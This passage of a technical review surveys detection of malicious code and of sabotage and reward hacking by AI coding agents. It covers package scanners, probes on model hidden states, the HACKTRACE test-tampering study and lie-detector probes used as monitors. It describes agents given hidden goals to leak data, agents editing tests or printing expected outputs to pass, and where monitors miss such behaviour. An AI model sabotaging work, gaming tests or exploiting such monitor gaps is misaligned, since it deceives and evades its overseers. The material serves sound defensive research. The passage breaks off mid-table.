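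A single change rarely shows why someone made it. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), a report on a meeting about software supply chains, quotes industry participants who said they could infer intent only from a commit's outcomes. Participants at a later meeting, described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026), suggested also considering the contributor's past. But a contributor's past can mislead too. The attacker who put a backdoor into the compression library XZ Utils first earned the maintainer's trust with harmless commits, which a defect predictor would have counted as experience.

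Many lessons from defect prediction still apply, because they don't depend on why the code is bad. Most alarms for rare events are false, tests that mix old and new data exaggerate accuracy, and people who review many harmless items stop reading closely. The closest practical evidence on deliberate harm comes from registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python), where anyone can publish a code package for others to install, and attackers regularly publish malicious ones.

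### Looking for malicious commits

Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Anomalicious*, came close to applying defect prediction directly to malicious commits. Their tool checks each commit against seven rules without reading the code. The rules consider, for example, whether the change is unusually large, whether it touches sensitive files like build settings, and whether the author has edited those files before. The tool flags a commit that breaks enough of the rules.

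Gonzalez and colleagues found only 15 suitable repositories with a known malicious commit, and the same malware had infected 13 of them. Their tool detected 8 of the 15 malicious commits. It flagged 114 commits in total, so about 1 in 14 of those flagged was a known malicious commit. The seven it missed all came from people who counted as trusted contributors. The detection rate is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the tool's thresholds using the same repositories.

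The tool also flagged 34 of 8,978 commits in the web framework Angular.js, which had no known malicious commits. Most of the flagged commits changed build tools, dependencies and other infrastructure. Gonzalez and colleagues concluded that the reports gave maintainers too little insight into each commit's purpose.

*Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022) describes classifiers that compare each new version of a package with the one before and look for unusual changes, much as just-in-time defect prediction does. Combined with a search for copies of known malware and a check to remove false alarms, the classifiers helped find 95 previously unknown malicious packages.

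Another option is to watch what the changed program does. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool for finding backdoors, which give an attacker hidden access to a system.

1. Lily runs the new version of the program on automatically generated inputs for ten minutes. It records which kinds of request each run makes to the operating system, such as opening a file.
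2. It compares each run with the new version's usual behavior on inputs saved from earlier tests.
3. If a run is unusual, Lily repeats it on the old version. It raises an alarm only if the old version behaves differently.

On average, Lily detected 90% of backdoored commits and flagged 0.2% of safe ones. For whole releases, which bundle many changes, the figures were 83% and 4.3%. These results are much better than Anomalicious's, but there were only 13 backdoored commits, some of them synthetic. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since 0.2% of the 432 safe commits is about one commit. Lily is designed to detect backdoors, not code that simply gives wrong answers, such as a faulty discount calculation.

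### Scanning the registries

Three teams have tested detectors on packages as they were published. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (2023) reports results for the detector Cerebro on npm and PyPI. Gao, Sun and colleagues (*MalGuard*, 2025) followed PyPI for five weeks. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (*One Detector Fits All*, 2025) followed it for 37 days and reported results at several thresholds, each set to allow a different false-positive rate.

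| Test | Packages scanned | Malicious packages found | False alarms | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* | 923,638 | 1,482 | 4,494 | 25% |
| Gao and colleagues | 64,348 | 113 | 31 | 78% |
| Montaruli and colleagues, 0.1% threshold | 91,949 | 92 | 81 | 53% |
| Montaruli and colleagues, 1% threshold | 91,949 | 180 | 781 | 19% |
| Montaruli and colleagues, 10% threshold | 91,949 | 196 | 9,152 | 2% |

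Cerebro flagged about 0.5% of the harmless packages, but three quarters of its alarms were false. Its reported "false positive rate" of 81.5% for PyPI is the share of alarms that were wrong. Gao and colleagues had far fewer false alarms, but their count of confirmed finds doesn't show how many malicious packages they missed.

Montaruli and colleagues knew of 216 malicious packages in their data, so they could measure recall. Loosening the threshold from 0.1% to 1% raised recall from 43% to 83%. Loosening it further to 10% found only 16 more malicious packages and added more than 500 false alarms for each one.

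Registry maintainers have little time for false alarms. PyPI introduced malware scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many. In interviews, registry administrators have called even a false-positive rate of 0.01% unacceptably high. Montaruli and colleagues cite estimates that PyPI's maintainers have about 20 minutes a week for this work and need about a minute per alarm. They argue that their 0.1% threshold fits within that time because its false alarms would take 15 minutes a week. But maintainers have to check the true alarms too, which would bring the total to about 33 minutes. A stricter threshold of 0.05% would take about 21 minutes and find 77 of the 216.

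A company that checks only the packages it uses can be less strict. Montaruli and colleagues applied the 10% threshold to 1,596 releases of packages that a large software company relied on. It produced 46 false alarms in 37 days, or little more than one a day, for a false-positive rate of about 3% rather than 10%. None of the packages came under attack during the test, so the test provides no evidence about recall.

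### Capability and intent

Harmless and malicious packages often use the same functions. For example, a function that runs system commands can help build a program or give an attacker control of the computer. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, argue that the main difference between detectors is how they infer code's purpose from what it could do. They ran 11 tools, some in several versions, on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 popular harmless packages.

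One version of the tool Packj flagged any package that used a sensitive function. It caught 99% of the malware but also flagged about 86% of the harmless packages. GENIE required much stricter evidence, such as several kinds of system data flowing to the same outside address. Nearly all its alarms were right, but it caught only 46% of the malware.

The best tool, IntelGuard, retrieves reports of similar known malware and gives them to a language model along with the code. It caught 94% of the malware with a precision of 98%. SocketAI, which used the same language model without the reports, caught 44%. Other differences in design contributed to the gap, including SocketAI's instruction to the model to question its own suspicions. Still, the result suggests that a language model judges intent better when it has precedents, and sabotage by AI systems lacks them.

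The 98% precision also owes a lot to the test data, nearly half of which was malware. IntelGuard wrongly flagged 108 harmless packages, or 1.5%. If malware were as rare as in the data from Montaruli and colleagues, only about one alarm in eight would be right. (The true figure might be somewhat better, because popular packages set off more false alarms than typical ones.)

Detectors trained on old malware also lost accuracy. One decision tree caught 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. Guo and colleagues found that malware had become simpler over this period and more like ordinary code, so the old signs of malice no longer distinguished the two. A newer tool trained on more recent examples also fell from 90% to 66% on the 2023 packages, while IntelGuard stayed above 91%.

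Gao and colleagues found a similar decline when they trained models on packages from 2021 and 2022. The recall of one standard method, XGBoost, fell from 80% on packages from those years to 53% on packages from 2024.

Package scanners probably have an easier job than monitors looking for sabotage. About 80% of the malware that Guo and colleagues examined used no techniques to avoid detection, which they attribute to npm not scanning packages before publication. The malicious packages in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) were also short, with a median length of 36 lines, whereas a sabotaged change might be a few lines in a large and otherwise legitimate project.

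Ryan and colleagues tested 13 language models on such packages. The models caught most of the malware but often flagged safe packages too. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. This part of the test used only 10 malicious and 93 safe packages, so missing one malicious package lowers recall by ten percentage points.

In a larger test, the models had to identify what made each of 370 malicious packages malicious. Their average F1 was 0.69 for naming the general type of behavior and 0.48 for naming the specific signs. The models recognized familiar code patterns but missed signs that depended on context or on the author's intent. Ryan and colleagues recommend using language models to pick out suspicious packages for people to review.

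### Sabotaged research code

A benchmark from April 2026 measured how well models and people detect sabotage in machine learning research. It contains nine research codebases, each with an honest version and one or two sabotaged versions that change the main finding. Auditors received a paper and its code, with a 50% chance that the code was sabotaged. They estimated the probability of sabotage and listed up to five fixes in order of preference.

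| Auditor | AUC | Correct fix ranked first | Correct fix among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |
| People assisted by language models | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |

The best model's AUC is well above chance but much too low to rely on, especially since real sabotage would occur in far fewer than half of codebases.

The people did slightly worse overall, though they were about as good at finding the fix. They had two hours per audit and received a report from another model, GPT-5.2, so their results don't show how well people do without help. Some gave high probabilities much more readily than others, which lowers AUC when the scores are pooled, even if each person ranks codebases well.

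Honest research code also contains bugs and odd choices. These made the people, Gemini and GPT-5.2 too suspicious, and most of their estimates were above 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 was not suspicious enough and usually gave estimates below 50%, even when it had proposed the correct fix. The hard part was often deciding whether something suspicious was deliberate or an honest mistake.

The scores come from only nine codebases, so they are a rough guide to what models could do in early 2026. Stronger models have come out since and may do considerably better.

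### Developers working with a sabotaging agent

Researchers at Northeastern University tested whether developers notice sabotage while working with a coding agent. The newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership describes the study in *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?* Each of 107 developers spent five hours building an online shop with one of four agents. The agent had a hidden second goal of sending synthetic personal data to an outside address. About 70% of the developers had written code for more than three years, and 86% reported a security-related background.

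The developers accepted the malicious code in 83 of the 88 sessions without a monitor (94%). Their detection rate of about 6% was lower than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused.

In the other 19 sessions, a cheaper language model watched the agent and displayed security warnings. It correctly flagged the sabotage in 16 of them, but in 9 of those 16 the developer merged the code anyway. In 6 of those 9, the developer had barely reviewed the code. The monitor's recall was 84%, but the monitor and the developer together stopped only 7 of the 19 attempts, or 37%.

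With so few monitored sessions, the share of developers who would ignore a correct warning could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 77%. The study also covered only one application, one kind of sabotage and one simple monitor. But the low detection rate without a monitor is hard to attribute to chance and is strong evidence against relying on developers' ordinary approval to catch this kind of sabotage.

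If the monitor had held the code back until a second person reviewed it, the 9 developers could not have merged it on their own. How disruptive such a rule would be depends on how often the monitor would stop honest work, which this study could not measure because every agent in it was a saboteur.

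## Reading code correctness from a model's internal states

The simplest internal signals are token probabilities. Researchers were using them to look for bugs years before language models could write useful programs.

### Surprising lines

Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, tested whether buggy lines look improbable to a language model. Their model simply counted how often each token appeared next to its neighbors, in the rest of the project and in the same file. For each line they computed the entropy, which is the average surprise per token in bits:

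$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 P(t_i \mid h_i)$$

Here $t_i$ is a token and $h_i$ its neighbors. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 has 6 bits.

The data came from 8,296 bug fixes in ten Java projects. When a fix removed only one or two lines, those lines had about 1.7 bits more entropy than other lines. The gap fell to about 0.8 bits when fixes of up to 30 lines were included, perhaps because large fixes also remove lines only indirectly involved in the bug.

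In one example, a developer called `setSuccess` in a file that used `trySuccess` in three other places. The line had an entropy of 6.0 bits before the fix and 1.3 after it. But in another example, a developer copied a line and forgot to change a variable name. Because the buggy line matched existing code, fixing it raised the line's entropy by 5.75 bits.

Entropy alone was a weak guide for reviewers. If a reviewer could read only 5% of the lines, starting with the most surprising ones was 17% better than reading in random order. Ray and colleagues then compared each line's entropy with that of other lines of the same type and accounted for how often that type had been buggy. With these changes, the ranking was more than twice as good as random order.

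Entropy is harder to use when the same model writes the code and supplies the probabilities. The model mostly chooses tokens it gives a high probability, so even its mistakes tend to have low entropy. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) tested thousands of lines that models had written to complete existing code. Of the lines with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% passed the tests.

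The average token probability isn't really an estimate of whether a line is correct. If each of a line's 20 tokens has a probability of 0.95, the average is 0.95, but the probability of the whole line is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. The whole-line probability isn't an estimate of correctness either, because many different lines can do the same job.

Spiess and colleagues measured how far confidence was from correctness. They sorted outputs into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its outputs that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

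$$ECE = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\left|\text{correct}_k - \text{confidence}_k\right|$$

A model that is always 90% confident but right half the time has a calibration error of 0.4. Spiess and colleagues found errors from 0.09 to 0.73 across different models, tasks and measures of confidence. They could usually reduce the error by fitting a logistic regression that converts the scores into probabilities. But the conversion leaves the outputs in the same order, so it doesn't help a reviewer decide what to read first.

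### Building a correctness direction

A model computes its token probabilities from its final hidden states, so the hidden states contain at least as much information as the probabilities. One way to use this information is to look for a direction in the hidden states that separates correct programs from incorrect ones.

1. Collect tasks that each have a correct and an incorrect program. Run the model on each task and program, and record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token.
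2. Average the hidden states of the correct programs, do the same for the incorrect ones, and subtract the second average from the first.
3. To score a new program, record its hidden state at the same layer and token and measure how far it extends in that direction.

If $\bar a_+$ and $\bar a_-$ are the two averages and $h(x)$ is the hidden state for program $x$, the direction and the score are

$$v = \bar a_+ - \bar a_-, \qquad s(x) = \frac{h(x) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

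Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, where the first tends to be higher for correct programs and the second for long ones.

| Task | Correct program | Incorrect program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 9) | (1, 2) | (3, 7) |
| B | (6, 3) | (3, 8) | (3, −5) |
| Average | (5, 6) | (2, 5) | (3, 1) |

The direction is (3, 1), and its length is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16. A new program at (5, 4) scores (15 + 4)/3.16, or 6.0, and one at (2, 4) scores 3.2, so the first looks more likely to be correct. But a very long program at (3, 12) scores 6.6, higher than both. The correct programs in the sample happened to be slightly longer on average, so the direction partly measures program length.

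Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and people usually can't tell what any one of them means. The score can rank several programs for the same task, but it has no natural cutoff, which a monitor needs when it checks one change at a time.

### Principal components and trained probes

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the differences between paired programs vary most. It first subtracts the average difference, (3, 1), from each difference in the table, which leaves (0, 6) and (0, −6). These vary only in the second number, so the first principal component is (0, 1), which measures only length. PCA works well if correctness is instead the main source of variation among the differences. Even then, researchers need labeled examples to tell which end of the direction corresponds to correct code.

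A trained probe's weights are fitted to predict the labels as well as possible, often with the same logistic regression that defect predictors use. In the example, the probe could put nearly all the weight on the first number and ignore length. But a probe with thousands of weights can memorize its training examples if there are only a few hundred.

More complicated probes have not clearly been worth using. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026), probes that read a single token reached an AUC of 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Probes that read a sequence of tokens were not consistently better.

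Klassert also used probes to look for faulty lines. When the program was known to be wrong, the best probe ranked a faulty line in its top three 81% of the time. Finding faulty lines was much harder when correct programs were mixed in. A team could therefore use one probe to select suspicious programs and another to decide where to start reading them.

### Choosing a layer and a token

A model with 32 layers produces 9,600 hidden states for a program of 300 tokens. Researchers often use the hidden state at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole program, or the average over all tokens. They usually choose the layer by trying each one on a separate validation set.

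The best token and layer to read vary from model to model. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (Vu, Bui and colleagues, 2025) compared three models. The last token of the whole answer worked best for two of them, but the last token of the code itself was better for Code Llama. Later layers were more useful in one model, but the layer hardly mattered in another.

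Vu and colleagues therefore built AutoProbe, which learns where to look. It takes the first and last tokens of the answer and of the code, at regularly spaced layers. It then gives each hidden state $h_j$ a weight

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{w \cdot h_j}}{\sum_k e^{w \cdot h_k}}$$

and passes a combination of the weighted states to a classifier. Training sets $w$ and the classifier together. In one test, weighting the states raised accuracy from 70% to 76%.

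On standalone functions, AutoProbe was right 67% of the time on average across six models. A separate language model, o4-mini, was right 94% of the time from reading only the finished code. But these are old public tasks, and o4-mini may have seen their solutions in training. On code from larger projects, where o4-mini couldn't see the other files, AutoProbe was right 82% of the time and o4-mini 76%.

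But AutoProbe's accuracy greatly overstates what it had learned, because about 82% of the project code was incorrect, and calling everything incorrect would have been about as accurate. It had still learned something useful, since its F1, averaged over correct and incorrect code in proportion to their numbers, was about 0.78, compared with 0.73 for that rule.

### Picking the correct program out of four

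In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could use a correctness direction to pick the one correct program from four candidates. They used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tasks from two benchmarks. HumanEval has short, self-contained problems, and BigCodeBench has harder ones that use software libraries. The researchers built each direction by applying PCA to the model's internal states at the last token. The table gives the range of results across the four models. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

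| How the program was chosen | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest token probability | 5–6% | 21–37% |
| Asking the model for its confidence | 24–41% | 7–41% |
| Direction from the same benchmark | 50–56% | 41–61% |
| Direction from a few synthetic tasks | 12–33% | 26–63% |

Choices based on the direction were correct 41% to 63% of the time, using the better of the two sources for each model. Fitting the direction took a few seconds and at most 46 pairs of programs.

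The 5–6% result for token probability is strange, because random guessing would get 25%. The likely reason is that the correct candidate was always the benchmark's reference solution, while language models had written the three wrong ones. Language models tend to assign high probability to code written by other language models. A correctness direction could reflect the same difference and partly separate reference solutions from model-written code, much as a detector can learn the style of whoever planted its training defects.

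A second experiment removed that clue. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the team used the direction to choose the best one. On BigCodeBench, the direction from the same benchmark did worse than random choice for all four models. The direction from synthetic tasks beat random choice for three of the four, although it had done much worse in the first experiment. One language model had written both the correct and the incorrect synthetic programs, so authorship could not distinguish them.

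This result would be expected if the first experiment partly measured authorship. It doesn't prove that, because random choice and the direction from the same benchmark differed by only three to eight tasks out of 367 for each model. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues also say the different source of the candidates may explain the change. The probes by Klassert and by Vu and colleagues avoid this problem because the model itself wrote both the correct and the incorrect examples.

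### 576 configurations

Accuracy also depended on the details of the method. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tested 576 configurations with the same four models and two benchmarks in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. They compared PCA with subtracting averages, and using the last token with averaging over the program. They also varied the prompt wording and the source of the training programs.

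Subtracting the averages generally beat PCA on both benchmarks, but other choices that helped on one could hurt on the other. On BigCodeBench, one direction was right 71–77% of the time with hidden states averaged over the program, but only 48–54% with the last token. On HumanEval, the last token did better, at 65–75% compared with 50–64% for the average.

The source of the training programs mattered most on BigCodeBench. The table gives the mean accuracy over the other choices. MBPP+, a third benchmark, has beginner-level problems.

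| Training programs | Tested on BigCodeBench | Tested on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark | 52% | 50% |
| MBPP+ | 35% | 43% |
| Synthetic tasks | 22% | 42% |

Defect predictors trained on other projects had a similar problem, but many still ranked code well and mainly needed a new threshold. Choosing one program out of four requires only a ranking, so an accuracy of 22% means that the ranking had become useless and a new threshold could not fix it.

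Moving a probe to another model causes a similar loss. When Vu and colleagues trained AutoProbe on two other models and tested it on Code Llama, its F1 was 0.52, compared with 0.77 when they trained it on Code Llama's own hidden states. All three models had the same number of layers and the same hidden-state size, so the probe could run on Code Llama, but the values in that model's hidden states didn't represent the same things as in the other two.

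AutoProbe seemed to transfer much better between programming languages, with an average F1 of 0.80 on languages left out of training. However, the tasks were the same in every language, so the probe had already trained on attempts at each test task and could have done well just by learning which tasks were hard.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tried to build a direction that better isolated correctness. A correct and an incorrect program can differ in algorithm, variable names and length as well as in the mistake. So the team made small edits to correct solutions, such as replacing `==` with `!=`, and kept the edited versions that failed the tests. They paired each failing version with its original, so that the two programs differed only in the fault.

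On BigCodeBench, the resulting direction identified the correct solution in 83% of new pairs of this kind. When used to choose among the original four candidates, it was right only 20% of the time, compared with 57% for directions built from ordinary pairs. On HumanEval, the gap was much smaller, at 48% versus 53%.

Part of the BigCodeBench loss came from choosing the wrong layer. Selecting the layer using the benchmark's own programs raised accuracy from 20% to 33%. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the rest to the difference between a solution with one altered operator and an independent attempt that may have gone wrong in several ways.

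Authorship could be another reason, since an edited solution still has the style of the original. But accuracy did not recover when the team added language-model rewrites of the faulty programs. That counts against authorship as the main explanation, although the rewrites may have kept much of the original style.

### Predictions before the code exists

A probe can sometimes predict that a model's code will fail before the model has written any of it. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt for 444 LiveCodeBench tasks. A probe predicted with an AUC of 0.88 whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests.

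Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.66, so Di Cicco checked whether the probe was just measuring length. He used linear regression to predict each number in the hidden state from prompt length, subtracted the prediction and trained the probe on what was left. The AUC fell only to 0.84. A stronger comparison would have used the benchmark's labels of easy, medium and hard, because a probe might only be recognizing hard tasks.

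Probes that see the finished code may get much of their accuracy from measuring how difficult the task is. Klassert's best AUC on LiveCodeBench was 0.90, hardly higher than Di Cicco's, although the probe had access to the code. The two studies used different models and selections of tasks, so the comparison is rough. A probe that measures only difficulty gives every attempt at a task the same score, so it can't distinguish a good discount calculation from a bad one.

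In *PreMaQ* (2026), Wakamatsu, Ishimoto and colleagues, including Kamei of the 2013 just-in-time study, predicted how easy code would be to maintain. They measured this with two scores, one based on warnings from an automated checker and the other on the code's length and complexity. Across four models and 2,695 tasks, the predictions had average rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.65, respectively, with the scores of the finished code. The correlation for the share of tests passed was only 0.32.

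Di Cicco's AUC of 0.88 corresponds, at his pass rate, to a rank correlation of about 0.65, so his result on correctness looks unusually good. This may be because the models in *PreMaQ* passed most of the tests on some benchmarks, which left less variation to predict.

The two correlations for maintainability also fell, to 0.22 and 0.52, when Wakamatsu and colleagues trained on three benchmarks and tested on the fourth. The score with the 0.22 correlation depends partly on coding style, which may vary more between benchmarks than length and complexity do.

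They also measured how much the hidden states added beyond the text of the prompt. For each task that at least two models had solved, they used the predictions to choose the model whose code would be easiest to maintain. Predictions from the hidden states achieved 59.5% of the improvement in average quality that perfect choices would have made over random ones, and a small separate model that read only the prompt achieved 49.6%. Most of the benefit of using the hidden states was available without access to them.

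Predictions like these can still save work. Extracting the hidden states took about 0.15 seconds per task, so a team could send a difficult task to a stronger model, or set aside time for a reviewer, before the model generates any code.

### What the model represents as wrong

A probe that predicts failed tests from a model's hidden states does not show that the model itself represents the code as wrong. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that the rest of the model's computation might not be able to recover an answer from a hidden state even if an outside probe can.

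Two checks are useful. The first is to train the same probe on random labels. If it can learn those too, it is flexible enough to memorize, and its accuracy on the real labels is weaker evidence about the hidden states. The second, more direct check is to shift the hidden states along the correctness direction while the model runs. If the model's judgments of the code change as predicted, the direction probably has some role in how the model evaluates programs.

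A team that only wants to find ordinary bugs may not need to know what the model represents. A probe that works by recognizing difficult tasks can still help reviewers find code likely to contain bugs, if it stays accurate on the team's own code.

The distinction matters more when the question is why the code is wrong. Suppose one agent misreads the online shop's pricing rules and applies a discount twice, while another applies it twice on purpose. Both versions fail the same test. But the first agent may represent its code as correct, so a probe that detected only what the model represents as wrong would miss the mistake. The second agent might represent its code as wrong, which would be valuable evidence of sabotage. A probe trained on failed tests learns almost entirely from agents like the first, so high accuracy on ordinary bugs is little evidence that it would recognize the second.

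## Internal and output-based monitors compared

A probe that predicts bad code well may not be worth installing, because a monitor that only reads the code may do just as well. For example, a language model that read the finished code was far more accurate than AutoProbe on standalone functions.

A fair comparison would test both monitors on the same runs with the same labels, and measure recall at the same false-positive rate. The monitors would also need comparable training, because a probe fitted to thousands of labelled examples has an advantage over a language model that receives only a prompt. The comparison should also include cost, because a very large model that rereads everything might win but be too expensive to use. Two studies from 2026 meet most of these conditions, one on reward hacking and one on sabotage.

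### Attempted and successful shortcuts

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, tried to solve programming-contest problems. The model had up to three turns per problem and saw test results between turns. In one setting it could edit the tests as well as its own program. In the other the tests were read-only, so it could cheat only inside the program, for instance by printing the expected outputs.

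GPT-5.4 labelled 136,900 of the runs. A simple rule labelled the rest as honest, because they had failed the tests without changing them. A person checked 305 of the labels and agreed with 97% of them.

The labels distinguish attempted shortcuts from successful ones. Suppose an agent working on the online shop deletes a failing test of the discount code, but another test still fails. The agent's attempt to cheat hasn't worked, so if only successful cheats are labeled bad, this run becomes an example of good behavior. The table shows how well three monitors ranked attempts above honest runs after training on each kind of label, in the setting with editable tests.

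| Monitor | AUC, trained on attempts | AUC, trained on successes |
|---|---|---|
| 22 features of the final files | 0.991 | 0.246 |
| CodeBERT, a small language model trained on the files' text | 0.981 | 0.252 |
| Probe on the agent's hidden states | 0.981 | 0.650 |

An AUC of 0.246 is much worse than guessing. The successful cheats in the training data had all passed the visible tests, while most honest runs had failed them, so a monitor could score well partly by detecting signs of passing. Failed cheats often lack those signs. The choice of label mattered much less with read-only tests. Where it mattered, it had a far larger effect than the choice between text and hidden states.

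### AUC within each problem

Agents cheat more often on some problems than on others, so a monitor can score well just by recognizing the problem. If 9 of 10 runs on problem A are cheats but only 1 of 10 on problem B, a monitor that scores every run on A as 1 and every run on B as 0 has an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, although it can't distinguish a cheat from an honest attempt at either problem.

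Jiang and colleagues therefore computed the AUC separately for each problem and averaged the results:

$$AUC_{within} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} AUC_p$$

Here $P$ is the set of test problems that had both cheating and honest runs, 239 of the 315. The imaginary monitor would score 0.5 on this measure. None of the test problems appeared in the training data.

### File features, a probe and both together

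The simplest monitor in the comparison was a logistic regression on 15 structural features that describe how the agent changed the test file. A larger version added seven features of the program itself, such as whether the expected outputs appear in it word for word.

The main probe scores every token using the agent's hidden states at two layers, then averages the eight highest scores. Averaging all the scores could hide a cheat that takes up only a few tokens. If 8 tokens in a 600-token answer scored 5 and the others scored 0, the average of all the scores would be 0.07, while the average of the top eight would be 5.

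The combined monitor puts the scores of the 22 features and three versions of the probe on a common scale and adds them. The table gives within-problem AUCs and the extra time needed to check one run.

| Monitor | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 code-structure features | 0.816 | 0.988 | 0.500 | 0.4 |
| 22 file features | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 | 1.2 |
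| CodeBERT | 0.969 | 0.981 | 0.945 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, asked whether the files show a shortcut | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 | 35.7 |
| Probe on a second reading of the files | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 30.8 |
| Probe on the original hidden states | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 3.2 |
| Features and probes combined | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 8.4 |

The 15 features were nearly perfect when the agent could edit the tests. When it couldn't, every run had the same values for these features, so every comparison was a tie and the AUC was exactly 0.500, no better than chance. The features had an advantage when tests were editable, because GPT-5.4 was given the same analysis of test edits when it labelled the runs.

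Over all problems, the difference between the probe (0.987) and the 22 features (0.985) was well within sampling error. The features did better when the tests were editable and the probe did better when they were read-only, which helps explain why combining them worked so well.

The tie disappeared when one threshold had to serve every problem. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the features caught 75% of the shortcuts, the probe 92% and the combination 99%. With 7,944 shortcuts in the test data, that means roughly 2,000, 640 and 60 misses. Within-problem AUC compares only runs on the same problem, so it doesn't show whether a score of 0.8 means the same thing on two different problems. (The thresholds came from one half of the test problems and were applied to the other half, which is a reasonably fair way to set them.)

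This doesn't show that hidden states contain much information that the text lacks. When the tests were read-only, 93% of the cheating programs included a comment naming the shortcut, so the probe may have been detecting the agent's description of what it was doing. The comparison with a prompted language model is also limited, because the only one tested was the small model that had written the code.

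On a second coding model, Llama-3.1-8B, the file features clearly outperformed the main probe, with an AUC of 0.995 compared with 0.920. Nearly all of that model's shortcuts were test edits. Adding the probes to the features lowered the AUC to 0.987, so a combined monitor can do worse than its best part alone.

One clear advantage of the probe is that it can run before the agent has finished, whereas the file features describe finished files. The probe's AUC was 0.917 halfway through the final turn and 0.949 at three quarters. However, Jiang and colleagues measured progress through the turn, not the time remaining before the shortcut, so an early alarm might still come too late to prevent it.

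### Unfamiliar shortcuts

To test the probe on unfamiliar shortcuts, Jiang and colleagues removed one kind at a time from the bad examples in its training data. The probe still detected programs that printed memorized answers (AUC 0.992) and programs with special branches for the test inputs (0.999). These two shortcuts are similar, so training on one probably helps with the other. But the AUC for test tampering fell from 0.968 to 0.764 when the probe had trained on no examples of it.

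Results on another benchmark depended on how the probe combined its token scores. The version that averages the top eight scores fell to 0.634, while a version that learns how much weight to give each token reached 0.917. The ranking reversed when both were trained only on runs with editable tests and tested on runs with read-only ones, where the top-eight version scored 0.959 and the other 0.671. Good results in one new setting didn't predict good results in another, which is also true of defect predictors on new projects.

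Jiang and colleagues elicited the shortcuts with prompts that invited them. When the tests were editable, they told the model to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY". When the tests were read-only, they told it that printing the expected outputs would count as success. After they removed the invitation from the read-only prompt, only 37 of 4,000 runs (0.9%) contained a shortcut. At its original 1% threshold, the main probe caught 27 of the 37 and flagged only about 0.1% of the honest runs. This is encouraging, but 37 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

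Removing the same phrase from the editable-test prompt made little difference, and 19.5% of those runs still contained a shortcut. The prompt still said that passing the tests was the only goal and that the agent could edit both files. So how often an agent cheats in ordinary work probably depends on both what it can edit and what people tell it.

### A lie detector applied to sabotage

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), mainly at the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, approached sabotage indirectly in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes to detect statements that the model represents as false. Their training set, FIBS, holds 163,016 conversations, half of which contain such a statement. Most of the conversations come from existing data sets. For instance, an assistant gives a true or false answer, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies "Yes" or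 "No". The text shows which replies are lies, so the same labels can be used to train probes for any model.

The probes then become sabotage monitors in four steps.

1. After each of the agent's actions, add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?"
2. Fill in the answer "No." and record the probe's score for it.
3. Replace the answer with "Yes." and record the score again.
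4. Subtract the second score from the first. If the agent has done something unauthorized, "No." is the lie, so the difference should be large.

The study compared four types of probe. Two score each of six layers separately, one with a linear formula and the other with a small neural network, and then average the scores. The third, called EFC, combines the layers and measures how the resulting values vary together across tokens. The fourth is a small transformer, the kind of network that language models use, which combines information across both tokens and layers.

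Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on agents doing simulated work, with and without a secret side task. They used 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, which includes everyday tasks such as repaying friends after a trip, paired with side tasks such as sending money to someone else. They also used 628 system administration tasks from BashArena, where side tasks include leaking passwords and disabling a firewall.

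The competing monitors were language models that read the user's request and the agent's messages, tool calls and results. They did not see the agent's reasoning or its secret instructions. They rated how suspicious its steps were, from 0 to 100.

When the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe had an AUC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena, compared with 97.7% for the best action-only monitor. On BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The monitors differed much more in recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The table gives recall on BashArena, measured on the same steps for each monitor.

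| Agent | EFC probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 | The agent's own model as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
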